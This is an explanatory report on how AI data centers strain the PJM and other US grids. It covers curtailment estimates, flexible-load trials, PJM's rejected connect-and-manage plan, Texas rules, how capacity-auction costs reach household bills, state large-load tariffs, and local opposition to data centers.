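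Their data covered every hour from 2016 to 2024, in areas with 95% of the country's summer peak. For each area, they took the highest demand recorded in summer and in winter as the most the system could serve. They added a constant new load to every hour and assumed that it would give up any power above those limits:

curtailment rate = energy cut in a year ÷ energy used at full power all year

They increased the new load until the rate, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen limit.

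| Curtailment rate | New load served | Hours a year with a cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Most of the cuts are partial. A rate of 0.25% is equivalent to 22 hours a year at zero power, but the cuts are spread over 85 hours. On average, the new load keeps at least half its power in 88% of those hours and at least three quarters in 60%.

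Suppose a utility can supply 10,000 MW and a data center draws a constant 500 MW when running normally. For all but 80 hours of the year, other customers use 9,500 MW or less, so the data center can run normally. The table shows the other 80 hours.

| Hours a year | Other customers' demand | Left for the data center | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 MW | 0 MW | 500 MW |
| 15 | 9,800 MW | 200 MW | 300 MW |
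| 60 | 9,600 MW | 400 MW | 100 MW |

The cuts add up to 13,000 MWh, or 0.3% of the 4.38 million MWh the data center would use at full power all year. Without the cuts, the utility would need another 500 MW of capacity, plus reserves, mostly to cover those 80 hours.

Of the 22 areas, PJM has the most room for new demand, about 18 GW at a 0.5% curtailment rate. Its latest auction fell 6.8 GW short. Based on the auction's figures, that gap would close if customers responsible for about 7.3 GW of the forecast peak demand agreed not to draw power from the grid at the peak.

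### What the estimate leaves out

Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate. It covers generating capacity but not power lines, and the 18 GW can't all go to a crowded cluster such as northern Virginia, where transmission is already tight.

The method also assumes that a system that once met a record peak can supply that much power again whenever needed. It applies the summer limit to spring and fall, when owners shut down many plants for repairs. Plants also break down on hot days, as they did in PJM on July 2, 2026. As solar power grows, the riskiest hours move toward the evening and no longer match the hours of highest demand.

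The speed of the response matters too. If a data center needs an hour to reduce its load, the grid operator must hold other reserves for that hour. But the voltage can jump when demand drops by thousands of megawatts at once, as it did in Virginia in July.

The rates are also nine-year averages, so a data center with a rate of 0.25% might have almost no cuts in a mild year and far more than 85 hours of them in a severe one. Data centers that have connected since 2024 without agreeing to any cuts have already used some of the grid's spare capacity.

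Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The study ignores the reserves that planners hold above the record peak, and it assumes that the new load's demand is always at its maximum, although real data centers draw less. These omissions don't cancel out neatly, because reserves exist to cover the same breakdowns that the study ignores. The 76 GW is best read as evidence that the potential is large, but a local study would have to show how much any one site could use.

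### Five ways to cut demand

Data centers can use less power during a shortage by delaying some of their work. Training an AI model can take weeks or months, and the software saves its progress at intervals. An operator can pause a training job during a shortage and resume it afterward, losing a few hours and any work since the last save. Serving users is harder to delay because someone is waiting for each answer, and it accounts for about 60% of an AI model's yearly energy use, compared with 30% for training, according to EPRI figures cited by Norris and colleagues.

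**Slow the chips.** The power a chip uses for calculation is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. A slower chip can often run at a lower voltage. If both fall by 10%, power falls by about 27%:

0.9 × 0.9² ≈ 0.73

The real saving is smaller, since memory and idle circuits also use power, but the job keeps running. Users may notice slower answers.

A company with data centers in several regions can send users' requests from a region that is short of power to one that has plenty. The receiving site needs spare chips and a copy of the model, and the extra distance adds a little delay. Idle chips are expensive, so few companies will keep many in reserve for a shortage elsewhere.

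**Batteries** let a data center draw less power from the grid without reducing its computing. A battery that supplies 500 MW for two hours has to hold 1,000 MWh. Batteries suit the brief reductions in the Duke study, but they may run out on a long hot evening, and they have to recharge before the next reduction.

When the grid is short, a data center can start its backup generators and keep its computers running, often for as long as the fuel lasts. Most of these generators burn diesel, and the pollution limits how often a site can use them.

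Cooling offers a smaller saving. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that it uses 30–40% of a data center's energy, but that estimate applies to older buildings. Epoch AI's assumption about peak overhead at hyperscalers implies that everything except the computing equipment, including cooling, accounts for only about 17% of a site's power.

### What the trials found

In the best-known test, in 2025, the startup Emerald AI and partners including Oracle and Nvidia cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours during periods of peak demand on the grid. The cluster, in a commercial cloud data center in Phoenix, Arizona, was running a typical mix of AI jobs and still met their performance targets. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes the software, which responds to signals from the grid by slowing or pausing jobs that can tolerate it. The test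 used no batteries or special hardware.

A later trial used a 130 kW GPU cluster. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), by researchers from Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid, Nvidia and Oracle, reports that the cluster could reduce its load quickly, sustain the reduction, and adjust its power use to the carbon emissions of the electricity supply. High-priority jobs kept their normal service throughout.

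At the 0.25% rate in the Duke study, a 25% reduction would be enough in 50 of the 85 affected hours. In the other 35 hours, the site would need deeper cuts, or batteries or generators to cover the rest.

The trials were also tiny. A 1 GW data center uses more than 7,000 times as much power as the 130 kW cluster. The software may be able to handle that size, but the mix of work could be a problem. Operators can pause low-priority jobs on a shared cluster, but if one training job fills an entire data center, its chips work in step, and the operator has to slow the whole job. Several of the companies involved also have a financial interest in the result, since Emerald AI sells the software and Nvidia sells more chips if data centers connect sooner.

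In a 2012 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study cited by Norris and colleagues, data centers typically cut their load by 10% within 6 to 15 minutes. Google has since reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the Southeast, Europe and Taiwan.

### Why operators resist interruptible service

Data-center operators promise their customers almost constant service and may owe penalties if they don't provide it. In a leased building, the landlord often has no control over the tenants' servers and would have to negotiate with each tenant over whose servers slow down and who gets paid. Norris and colleagues add that payments for cutting power demand have usually been too small to cover the cost and trouble.

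In Epoch AI's model, a site with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, and electricity makes up only 7% of that. Chips that earn enough to cover their cost should therefore keep running until the price of power rises more than tenfold. Cryptocurrency mines stop at much lower power prices because their computing is worth less. In one month, a Texas mining company earned more from cutting its power demand than from mining Bitcoin.

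But the cuts in the Duke study would be rare enough to be affordable. If the site simply lost 0.5% of its computing each year, the cost would be about

$8.5 billion × 0.5% ≈ $43 million

which is less than two days of the site's total cost. The loss would be larger if the computing earned more than it cost, but so would the loss from waiting for a grid connection. An operator that can open even a month earlier by accepting cuts comes out well ahead.

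Some customers could also save on capacity charges. Under the June version of PJM's plan (PJM, 2026), data centers subject to cuts would not pay these charges. At the current capacity price of $325 per MW-day, a site with a peak demand of 1.2 GW would save about $130 million a year, three times the cost of the lost computing.

A stronger objection is that the average number of hours lost is a poor guide to the worst case. A lender financing a $30 billion site wants to know the maximum number of hours the site could lose, how much warning it would get and when its obligation to cut power use ends. Contracts can set all three, but PJM's plan left more uncertain because the obligation depended on how much capacity the whole region had in a given year.

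### PJM's connect-and-manage plan

Under connect and manage, a large customer can join the grid before there is enough generating capacity to serve it, as long as it accepts cuts when power is short. PJM's version would have applied to new data centers of 50 MW or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*.

PJM changed the plan repeatedly before filing it. In May, PJM proposed applying it only in years when the region's auctions had secured less capacity than the reliability requirement. PJM would have decided after its last top-up auction, shortly before the delivery year began, so data centers would have had little warning. If PJM found that it no longer needed the cuts, the data centers already covered would have become permanently exempt.

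In late June, PJM replaced the mandatory cuts with a public registry of large loads and voluntary commitments, after members questioned its legal authority to order cuts. A month later, its board restored the mandatory cuts under the name Interim Resource Adequacy Service. PJM said the board's version would require new large loads to reduce demand or switch to on-site backup power "under specific, limited circumstances".

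A data center could avoid the obligation by bringing new capacity or by getting credit for capacity from the backstop procurement. White & Case says the new capacity would typically be gas turbines, or renewable power with long-duration batteries. PJM's May proposal also let a data center pay other customers to cut their demand, but the data center could still face cuts in any later shortage until five years in a row had passed without a shortage.

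PJM filed the plan with FERC on August 13, POWER Magazine reports. It asked utilities and other suppliers to bring enough new capacity to cover the combined peak demand of their new large loads. During an emergency, each zone without enough new capacity would have to cut demand in proportion to its share of the uncovered load, according to the American Public Power Association. If PJM were short by 2,000 MW and two zones had 3,000 MW and 1,000 MW of uncovered load, the first would cut 1,500 MW and the second 500 MW. States and local utilities would then decide which customers lost power, as Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* explains.

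Although the plan left that choice to the states, FERC rejected most of it on October 9 for intruding on state authority and possibly discriminating against some customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The commissioners wrote that the Federal Power Act "leaves to the states alone" the regulation of retail sales (quoted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026). FERC kept two small parts of the plan, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026).

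PJM's independent market monitor had wanted a stricter rule, under which large loads would wait in a queue until there was enough capacity to serve them. FERC denied the monitor's complaint too. According to RTO Insider, the commission said it was already dealing with the issues in other cases.

The October decision still allows voluntary arrangements. For example, data centers beside power plants pay no charge for generating capacity under FERC's non-firm service, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. On November 16, grid operators responded to FERC's June orders on large loads. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, while some other operators focused on flexible demand.

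PJM may also need the cuts less than it expected, at least until delayed data centers open, because lower forecasts could shrink its backstop procurement to 630 MW.

### Texas and the voluntary contracts

Texas could impose requirements that PJM couldn't because the state controls both retail service and most of ERCOT's rules. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, applies to sites of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when ERCOT orders rotating blackouts. ERCOT can also tell sites with enough backup generation to start it or cut their demand, but only after giving reasonable notice and using most of its other reserves.

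These are emergency powers, so they protect other customers from blackouts but don't let planners assume that a data center will be off at every peak. A second part of the law, closer to the Duke idea, directs ERCOT to set up a voluntary program that pays large customers to cut their demand with at least 24 hours' notice. Data centers can reschedule a training job in that time, but the program won't help when several power plants fail in an afternoon.

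In August 2025, Google signed contracts with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce AI computing when their grids are under stress. T&D World reports that Google will also fund a three-year program in PJM through the company Voltus, which will combine up to 100 MW of batteries, flexible demand and similar resources at local homes and businesses. Google's data centers can then keep running while these customers help balance the grid. In California, the utility PG&E has a pilot program that connects large customers sooner if they limit their demand when local equipment is at capacity.

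A data center and its utility can tailor a contract to the site, setting a notice period and a maximum number of hours of reduced power use. But the contract helps the region only if the grid operator counts on those reductions when deciding how much capacity to buy. If PJM still buys capacity for the data center's full peak demand, other customers get no benefit from the promised cuts until an emergency.

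### Backup generators in an emergency

The energy secretary can also call on backup generators at data centers under Section 202(c), the emergency power behind the orders to keep old plants open. An order can temporarily override air-pollution limits, and an owner that follows it is protected from penalties for exceeding them. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Department of Energy authorized ERCOT, PJM and other grid operators to call on these generators. The department estimated that the country had more than 35 GW of unused backup generation.

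PJM came close to using these generators on July 2 but never gave the order, so the authorization has been useful mainly as a last reserve. The July heat wave did not test how many generators would start or whether thousands of megawatts could switch in an orderly way. The uncontrolled switch in Virginia three weeks later showed that orderly switching matters.

The main objection is air pollution. Diesel engines emit fine particles and nitrogen oxides, and nitrogen oxides help form ozone on hot, sunny days, when a grid emergency is also most likely. Many backup generators meet a federal standard that allows up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour. If 3 GW of them ran for four hours, they could emit

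3 million kW × 4 hours × 6.4 grams ≈ 77 tonnes

in one evening, much of it near homes in a place like northern Virginia. In 2023, Virginia's environmental regulators dropped a plan to let data centers rely on diesel generators during grid shortages.

A few hours of diesel exhaust may be better than a blackout in a heat wave, which can also kill people, but routine use of diesel generators is harder to defend. Federal rules let emergency engines run as long as necessary when a site loses power, but generally limit testing and other non-emergency use to 100 hours a year, with further restrictions on running them to reduce demand. Even the lowest curtailment rate in the Duke study would mean cuts in 85 hours of an average year. A data center that accepts such cuts in order to connect early needs batteries, cleaner generators or computing that can wait.

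## Who pays, and how have voters and states responded?

Data centers raised the wholesale cost of electricity in PJM by about 11% in the first half of 2026, according to the region's independent market monitor. In other places, growing demand has often coincided with lower prices. Both can be true because new customers help pay for the grid when it has spare capacity, but make power scarcer for everyone when supply is tight.

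### From the grid to a household bill

A household in PJM pays its local utility or another supplier, which passes on three main wholesale costs: energy, transmission and capacity. The table shows the average cost per megawatt-hour (MWh) from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor. The last column applies the 2026 averages to a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month.

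| Cost | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Monthly cost for the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | $65 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | $18 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | $18 |
| Other | $1.73 | $2.32 | $2 |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 | $103 |

Energy accounted for most of the increase. The most expensive plant that PJM needs at a given moment generally sets the price for all of them, so extra demand when supply is tight raises the price of everyone's power. But electricity use in PJM grew only 2.5% between the two periods, and much of the extra cost came in a single month. In January 2026, when a winter storm strained the grid, wholesale power cost $15.2 billion, a third of the six-month total. Data centers added to demand during the storm, as other customers did, but that month's cost can't be attributed to them alone.

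Transmission charges repay the owners of high-voltage lines over decades, with a regulated profit. They rose only 5.6%, though lines utilities are now planning for data centers will add to them later. A developer usually pays for its own substation. The cost of upgrades deeper in the network is harder to assign to one customer, and PJM spreads part of the cost of its largest lines across the whole region. Howland (2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states faulted FERC's June order to PJM for not addressing who pays for these upgrades (*FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

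The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, warned that a data center can pay for a new power plant and still leave others to pay for the transmission lines, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM targets data centre demand with 6GW backstop auction*. For example, a data center in Virginia might pay for a plant in Ohio but not for the long lines between them.

The local utility adds the cost of its own wires, substations and staff. If it strengthens a neighborhood substation for a data center, state regulators decide whether the data center or all of the utility's customers pay for the work.

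### The $16.4 billion capacity bill

Capacity costs tripled between the two periods, and they are the part of the bill with the clearest link to data centers. In the auction for 2028/29, suppliers sold PJM 138,318 MW at the price cap of $325 per MW-day:

138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days ≈ $16.4 billion

Not every customer pays the auction price for capacity. Suppose a utility needs 5,000 MW and owns plants that count for 4,000 MW. It buys 5,000 MW at the auction price and sells 4,000 MW at the same price, so the auction price matters only for the remaining 1,000 MW. Its customers pay for the utility's own plants through regulated rates. Other suppliers have private contracts at prices agreed earlier. Households are most exposed in states where utilities no longer own power plants. Even there, the increase can take a year or more to reach their bills, because utilities often buy household supply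 in advance.

State regulators and utilities also decide how to divide wholesale costs among households, businesses and factories, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs*. Two families in different PJM states can therefore use the same amount of power but pay different amounts toward the costs of the same auction.

A rough calculation shows what full exposure would mean. Take a home that draws 2.5 kilowatts (kW) at the times PJM uses to measure peak demand. PJM wants about 0.94 kW of accredited capacity for each kilowatt of peak demand, and $325 per MW-day is 32.5 cents per kW-day:

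2.5 kW × 0.94 × $0.325 × 30 days ≈ $23 a month

At the 2024/25 price of $28.92 per MW-day, the same home would have paid about $2. The increase is roughly $21 a month.

Published estimates vary more widely. The 2025/26 auction price added about $10 a month to Pepco customers' bills in Washington, D.C., according to Energy-Storage.news. Energy Central's *PJM's latest capacity auction* reports that PJM expected the next auction to raise some customers' bills by 1.5–5%. NRDC projects that by 2028 the average household's bill will be about $70 a month higher than before the surge. That looks high if capacity is the only cause. Even at $555 per MW-day, the price in PJM's simulation without a cap, the home above would pay only about $39 a month for capacity, so NRDC must be assuming higher prices, higher household demand or other costs.

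Capacity charges are rising for large businesses too. An energy executive quoted by Utility Dive estimated that the monthly charge for a 10 MW industrial customer would rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. Most of that increase has already happened. Because the last two auctions cleared at nearly the same price, bills should change little when the new delivery year begins in June 2028.

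### How much of the bill is due to data centers?

Monitoring Analytics calculates what each auction would have cost without data centers. It removes their load from PJM's demand forecast, keeps the power plants' offers the same, and recalculates the price. It attributes the difference between the actual cost and the recalculated one to data centers.

| Delivery year | Data-center load in the forecast | Capacity bill | Attributed to data centers | Share |
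|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7.9 GW | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | 12.0 GW | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 17.1 GW | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 21.5 GW | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The charges attributed to data centers total $29.4 billion across the four auctions, or 46% of all capacity charges. The attributed amount per auction fell by a third even as data centers' forecast load nearly tripled. One reason is the price cap, which kept the actual bill from rising much after 2026/27. Another is that PJM's capacity bill would have grown from $5.4 billion to $10.1 billion even if no one had built or planned a data center.

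The monitor accepts a version of this point. In a comment quoted by RTO Insider, it said supply and demand might have become tight eventually, but slowly enough to leave "more time to permit market reactions". Its method can't account for those reactions. If owners would have closed more old plants without the data-center boom, the bill it calculates for a grid without data centers is too low, and the data centers' share is too high.

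Other customers bear only part of the $6.3 billion, because data centers pay capacity charges too. Data centers make up about 13% of the forecast peak for 2028/29, so if they all open and pay in proportion, they will cover about $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion. Everyone else would pay $14.3 billion instead of $10.1 billion, or roughly 40% more, mostly because of the higher price on capacity they would have needed anyway.

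Most of the cost comes from data centers that don't exist yet. In the 2027/28 auction, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion was for unbuilt projects, according to Utility Dive. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) calculates that forecasts of future data centers raised the cost of that auction by 61%, while existing and committed ones raised it by 4%. The association's members pay these charges, so it has a stake in the issue, but its numbers come from the monitor.

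Current bills reflect only the earlier auctions. Through July, a megawatt-hour in PJM cost $116.53, of which data centers accounted for $10.48, or 9% (Utility Dive). That is about $9 a month for a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. The monitor's figure excludes any effect on energy prices and transmission, so the total is probably higher.

Other analysts put more blame on PJM. The monitor estimated that PJM's new way of accrediting power plants by itself raised the bill for the 2025/26 auction by about $4.4 billion (Utility Dive). In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and they consider PJM's auction design the main reason power bills have risen by about 20%. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access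 to the rebuilt model.

These estimates overlap, so they can't be added together. For 2025/26, the monitor attributed $9.3 billion to data centers and $4.4 billion to accreditation, a total of $13.7 billion, but the bill rose by only $12.5 billion from the year before. When supply is short, removing either cause can lower the price sharply, so both estimates include some of the same dollars. Data centers are a large cause of PJM's capacity costs, but a bad accreditation rule would have cost far less in a market with plenty of supply.

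### Why more demand can also lower prices

Nationally, however, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in a 2025 journal article that states with faster growth in electricity demand between 2019 and 2024 tended to see average prices fall after inflation, or at least rise less than elsewhere. In North Dakota, demand grew by almost 40%, partly because of data centers, and inflation-adjusted prices fell. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) extends the data through 2025.

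The reason is that much of a utility's cost is fixed. Lines, substations and power plants cost about the same whether customers use them lightly or heavily:

average price = (fixed costs + energy costs) ÷ electricity sold

Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year, and a data center then adds 1 TWh.

| Situation | Fixed costs | Energy costs | Average price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1,000 million | $500 million | 15.0 cents |
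| The grid has room to spare | $1,000 million | $550 million | 14.1 cents |
| The utility has to build plants and lines | $1,200 million | $550 million | 15.9 cents |
| Scarcity raises energy prices by a fifth | $1,000 million | $660 million | 15.1 cents |

In this example, the average price falls as long as the data center adds less than $100 million a year in fixed costs and doesn't raise the market price of energy. Many utilities had enough spare capacity for this before 2025. PJM's capacity market ran short, and its higher price applies to old plants as well as new ones. The journal article covers a period before PJM's first large price increase, which took effect in June 2025.

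A lower average price also doesn't guarantee lower household bills. The average includes the data center, which often pays less per kilowatt-hour than a home because it takes power at high voltage and uses it steadily. In the second row, a data center that paid 8 cents would cover $80 million of the $1,550 million total, so the price for everyone else would fall only to 14.7 cents instead of 14.1. If the data center paid less than the 5 cents its energy costs, everyone else's price would rise.

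The national average price of electricity, adjusted for inflation, is 3% higher than in 2019, and most of that increase came in 2025, when prices rose 2.6% (Utility Dive). Before adjusting for inflation, household rates have risen 33% since 2019, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial customers. Residential gas rates rose even more than residential electricity rates.

The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* lists storm and wildfire damage, which climate change is making worse, among the other causes of higher bills. A utility that rebuilds lines after a hurricane recovers the cost from customers whether or not there is a data center nearby. The center argues that higher demand is speeding up these pressures on bills and adding its own.

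### If the data center never arrives

A utility has to build equipment for a large customer before that customer pays for any power, and someone has to pay for the equipment even if the customer changes its plans. Suppose a utility with one million other customers spends $300 million on lines and a substation for a 500 MW data center. The utility must collect $36 million a year to recover that money with interest, taxes and profit.

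| What happens | Data center pays per year | Others pay per year | Cost per other customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opens and covers the full cost | $36 million | $0 | $0 |
| It never opens and has no contract | $0 | $36 million | $3.00 a month |
| It never opens but owes 85% of the charge | $30.6 million | $5.4 million | $0.45 a month |
| Its contract has ended and no one uses the equipment | $0 | $36 million | $3.00 a month |

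Three dollars is a small sum for one project, but a utility that made the same mistake ten times would add $30 a month to each bill. (In practice the yearly cost falls as the equipment ages, and regulators can refuse to let a utility recover money it spent carelessly.)

States are trying to prevent this with special rates for large loads. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulators approved one for AEP Ohio, which serves the fast-growing data-center market around Columbus. It applies to new data centers larger than 25 MW. For up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up period, they must pay each month for at least 85% of the power they signed up for, even if they use less. They must also show that they can afford these payments, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel the project or can't meet their obligations.

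Each contract term covers a different risk. The minimum payment protects other customers if the site stays half empty, and the exit fee protects them if the owner leaves early. Neither helps much if the owner goes bankrupt, so utilities check the owner's finances or ask for collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee. The long contract gives the utility time to recover its money, though a power line can last 40 years and the Ohio contract ends after 12.

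After Ohio regulators approved the rate, AEP Ohio's list of data-center requests shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW. A developer that has applied in five places won't sign the required contract in all five, so these rates make demand forecasts more realistic as well as protecting customers.

AEP Ohio owns wires, not power plants, so its minimum payment doesn't cover generation. In November 2025, Virginia's regulators approved a rate for Dominion that covers generation too. Starting in 2027, new customers of at least 25 MW must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution demand and 60% of their generation demand.

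No state rate can recover what PJM's auctions have already added to the price of capacity. PJM can adjust the amount of capacity it needs in later top-up auctions, but the main auction's high price still applies to the capacity bought there. Partly for this reason, the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM in November to postpone its next auction, planned for December, until it had removed data centers from the forecast. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that they fear billions of dollars in unnecessary costs.

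PJM's backstop procurement would spread the risk over a longer period. Suppose a battery project sells PJM 500 MW of accredited capacity for 15 years at $500 per MW-day, with a top-up covering the difference between that price and the regular auction price. If the auction price stays at $325, the top-up is $32 million a year, or $479 million over the contract. If the data centers don't come and the auction price falls to $175, the top-up rises to $59 million a year. PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, objected in *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) that PJM's plan left other customers with this risk if either the data center or the power plant failed to materialize.

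*PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM, when it filed the plan, said its success depended on states protecting retail customers from cost shifts. PJM can bill a utility for the growth of its large loads, but the state then has to make sure the utility charges data centers rather than households.

### Can the companies keep their promise to pay?

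On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other data-center companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their energy and infrastructure needs. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep this pledge under PJM's current rules.

The capacity figures above support Bowring. A data center can pay every charge on its bill, including the full $325 per MW-day, and still raise the capacity price a New Jersey family pays. By the rough estimate above, data centers would pay $2.1 billion of the extra $6.3 billion for 2028/29, and other customers would pay the remaining $4.2 billion. To keep the promise, the companies would have to bring enough new supply to offset their effect on the price or reimburse other customers for the increase.

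Bowring wants to separate data centers from other customers. Data centers would sign 15-year contracts with new power plants or buy capacity in their own auction, while the regular auction served everyone else. If a data center failed to open, it and the power plant would bear the loss under their contract. PJM would leave future data centers out of the regular auction's demand forecast, so they couldn't raise its price. A separate auction would probably cost the data-center companies more, and it would still need enough developers willing to build. It also wouldn't help with energy prices if the new plants opened late.

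The large technology companies' pledge is easier to keep where a utility supplies one large customer under a detailed contract, as in Louisiana, though Meta's 15-year commitment there is shorter than the life of a gas plant. The pledge also doesn't bind smaller developers that didn't sign it.

The companies could afford to pay for a lot of grid equipment. Goldman Sachs estimates that the grid may need about $720 billion of spending through 2030 to meet rising data-center demand, according to the Star-Telegram's *AI's energy appetite is reshaping the electric grid*. This is separate from the $725 billion the companies plan to spend in 2026. Spread over five years, the grid spending comes to $144 billion a year, about a fifth of the companies' 2026 budget.

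If all the money were spent in the United States and cost customers 10% of the total each year through ordinary rates, they would pay $72 billion a year, or roughly 1.8 cents for each kilowatt-hour the country now uses. A home using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $16 more each month. The real increase should be smaller, because data centers will buy much of that electricity and pay their share, and utilities would have replaced some of the equipment anyway.

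### Moratoriums, new rules and ballots

Governors first tried to lower the auction price. Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro took legal action against PJM over rising costs, and the settlement produced the price cap, Techstrong IT reports. PJM's simulation estimates that the cap saved $13.3 billion in the 2028/29 auction alone, more than twice the amount the market monitor attributes to data centers. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a later report by the State of New Jersey, attributes weak investment partly to changing market rules, as PJM does, and partly to uncertainty about data-center growth.

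In the summer of 2026, states began to restrict data centers. In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on them, according to a Reuters report cited by VandeHei. In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an executive order setting strict requirements for new data centers, a year after boasting about a huge Amazon investment in the state. Texas paused approvals the same month for its audit. In Michigan, the Republican candidate for the US Senate backed a one-year moratorium, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, introduced a moratorium bill in Congress.

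These measures can limit future demand, but they will do little to lower current bills. New York has its own grid operator, so its moratorium has little direct effect on PJM's prices. Pennsylvania is in PJM, but a governor's order mainly directs state agencies, so it can make permits harder to get but can't change the price of capacity that PJM has already bought through May 2029.

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). North Dakota is also Berkeley Lab's example of how electricity demand can grow while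 prices fall, but one town's vote is too little evidence to establish a link.

Rising utility bills are probably the most widely shared complaint about data centers. They were the top concern in a poll described in Climate Power's *ICYMI* (2026), but Climate Power is an advocacy group that campaigns against Republicans on energy costs, so its poll isn't neutral evidence. Capital B reports that opponents of the projects cited water use and air pollution along with utility bills.

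Local votes are a poor way to lower electricity bills, which suggests that bills aren't the only motive. If a town in PJM rejects a data center and the developer builds it 50 miles away, the town still pays the regional capacity price. But it avoids the noise, diesel exhaust, demand on its water supply and loss of land. VandeHei calls data centers "proxy fights" over AI, jobs, the environment and energy. A poll can rank these concerns, but ballot results don't show how many people would have voted differently if their bills had stayed flat.

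The opposition is also creating financial risk for the industry. In July, the credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned that new taxes, restrictions and moratoriums could weaken the credit of data-center projects, Utility Dive reports. If lenders then charge more or back out, some of the data centers in PJM's forecast will never open, even though customers will already have paid more for capacity because of them.
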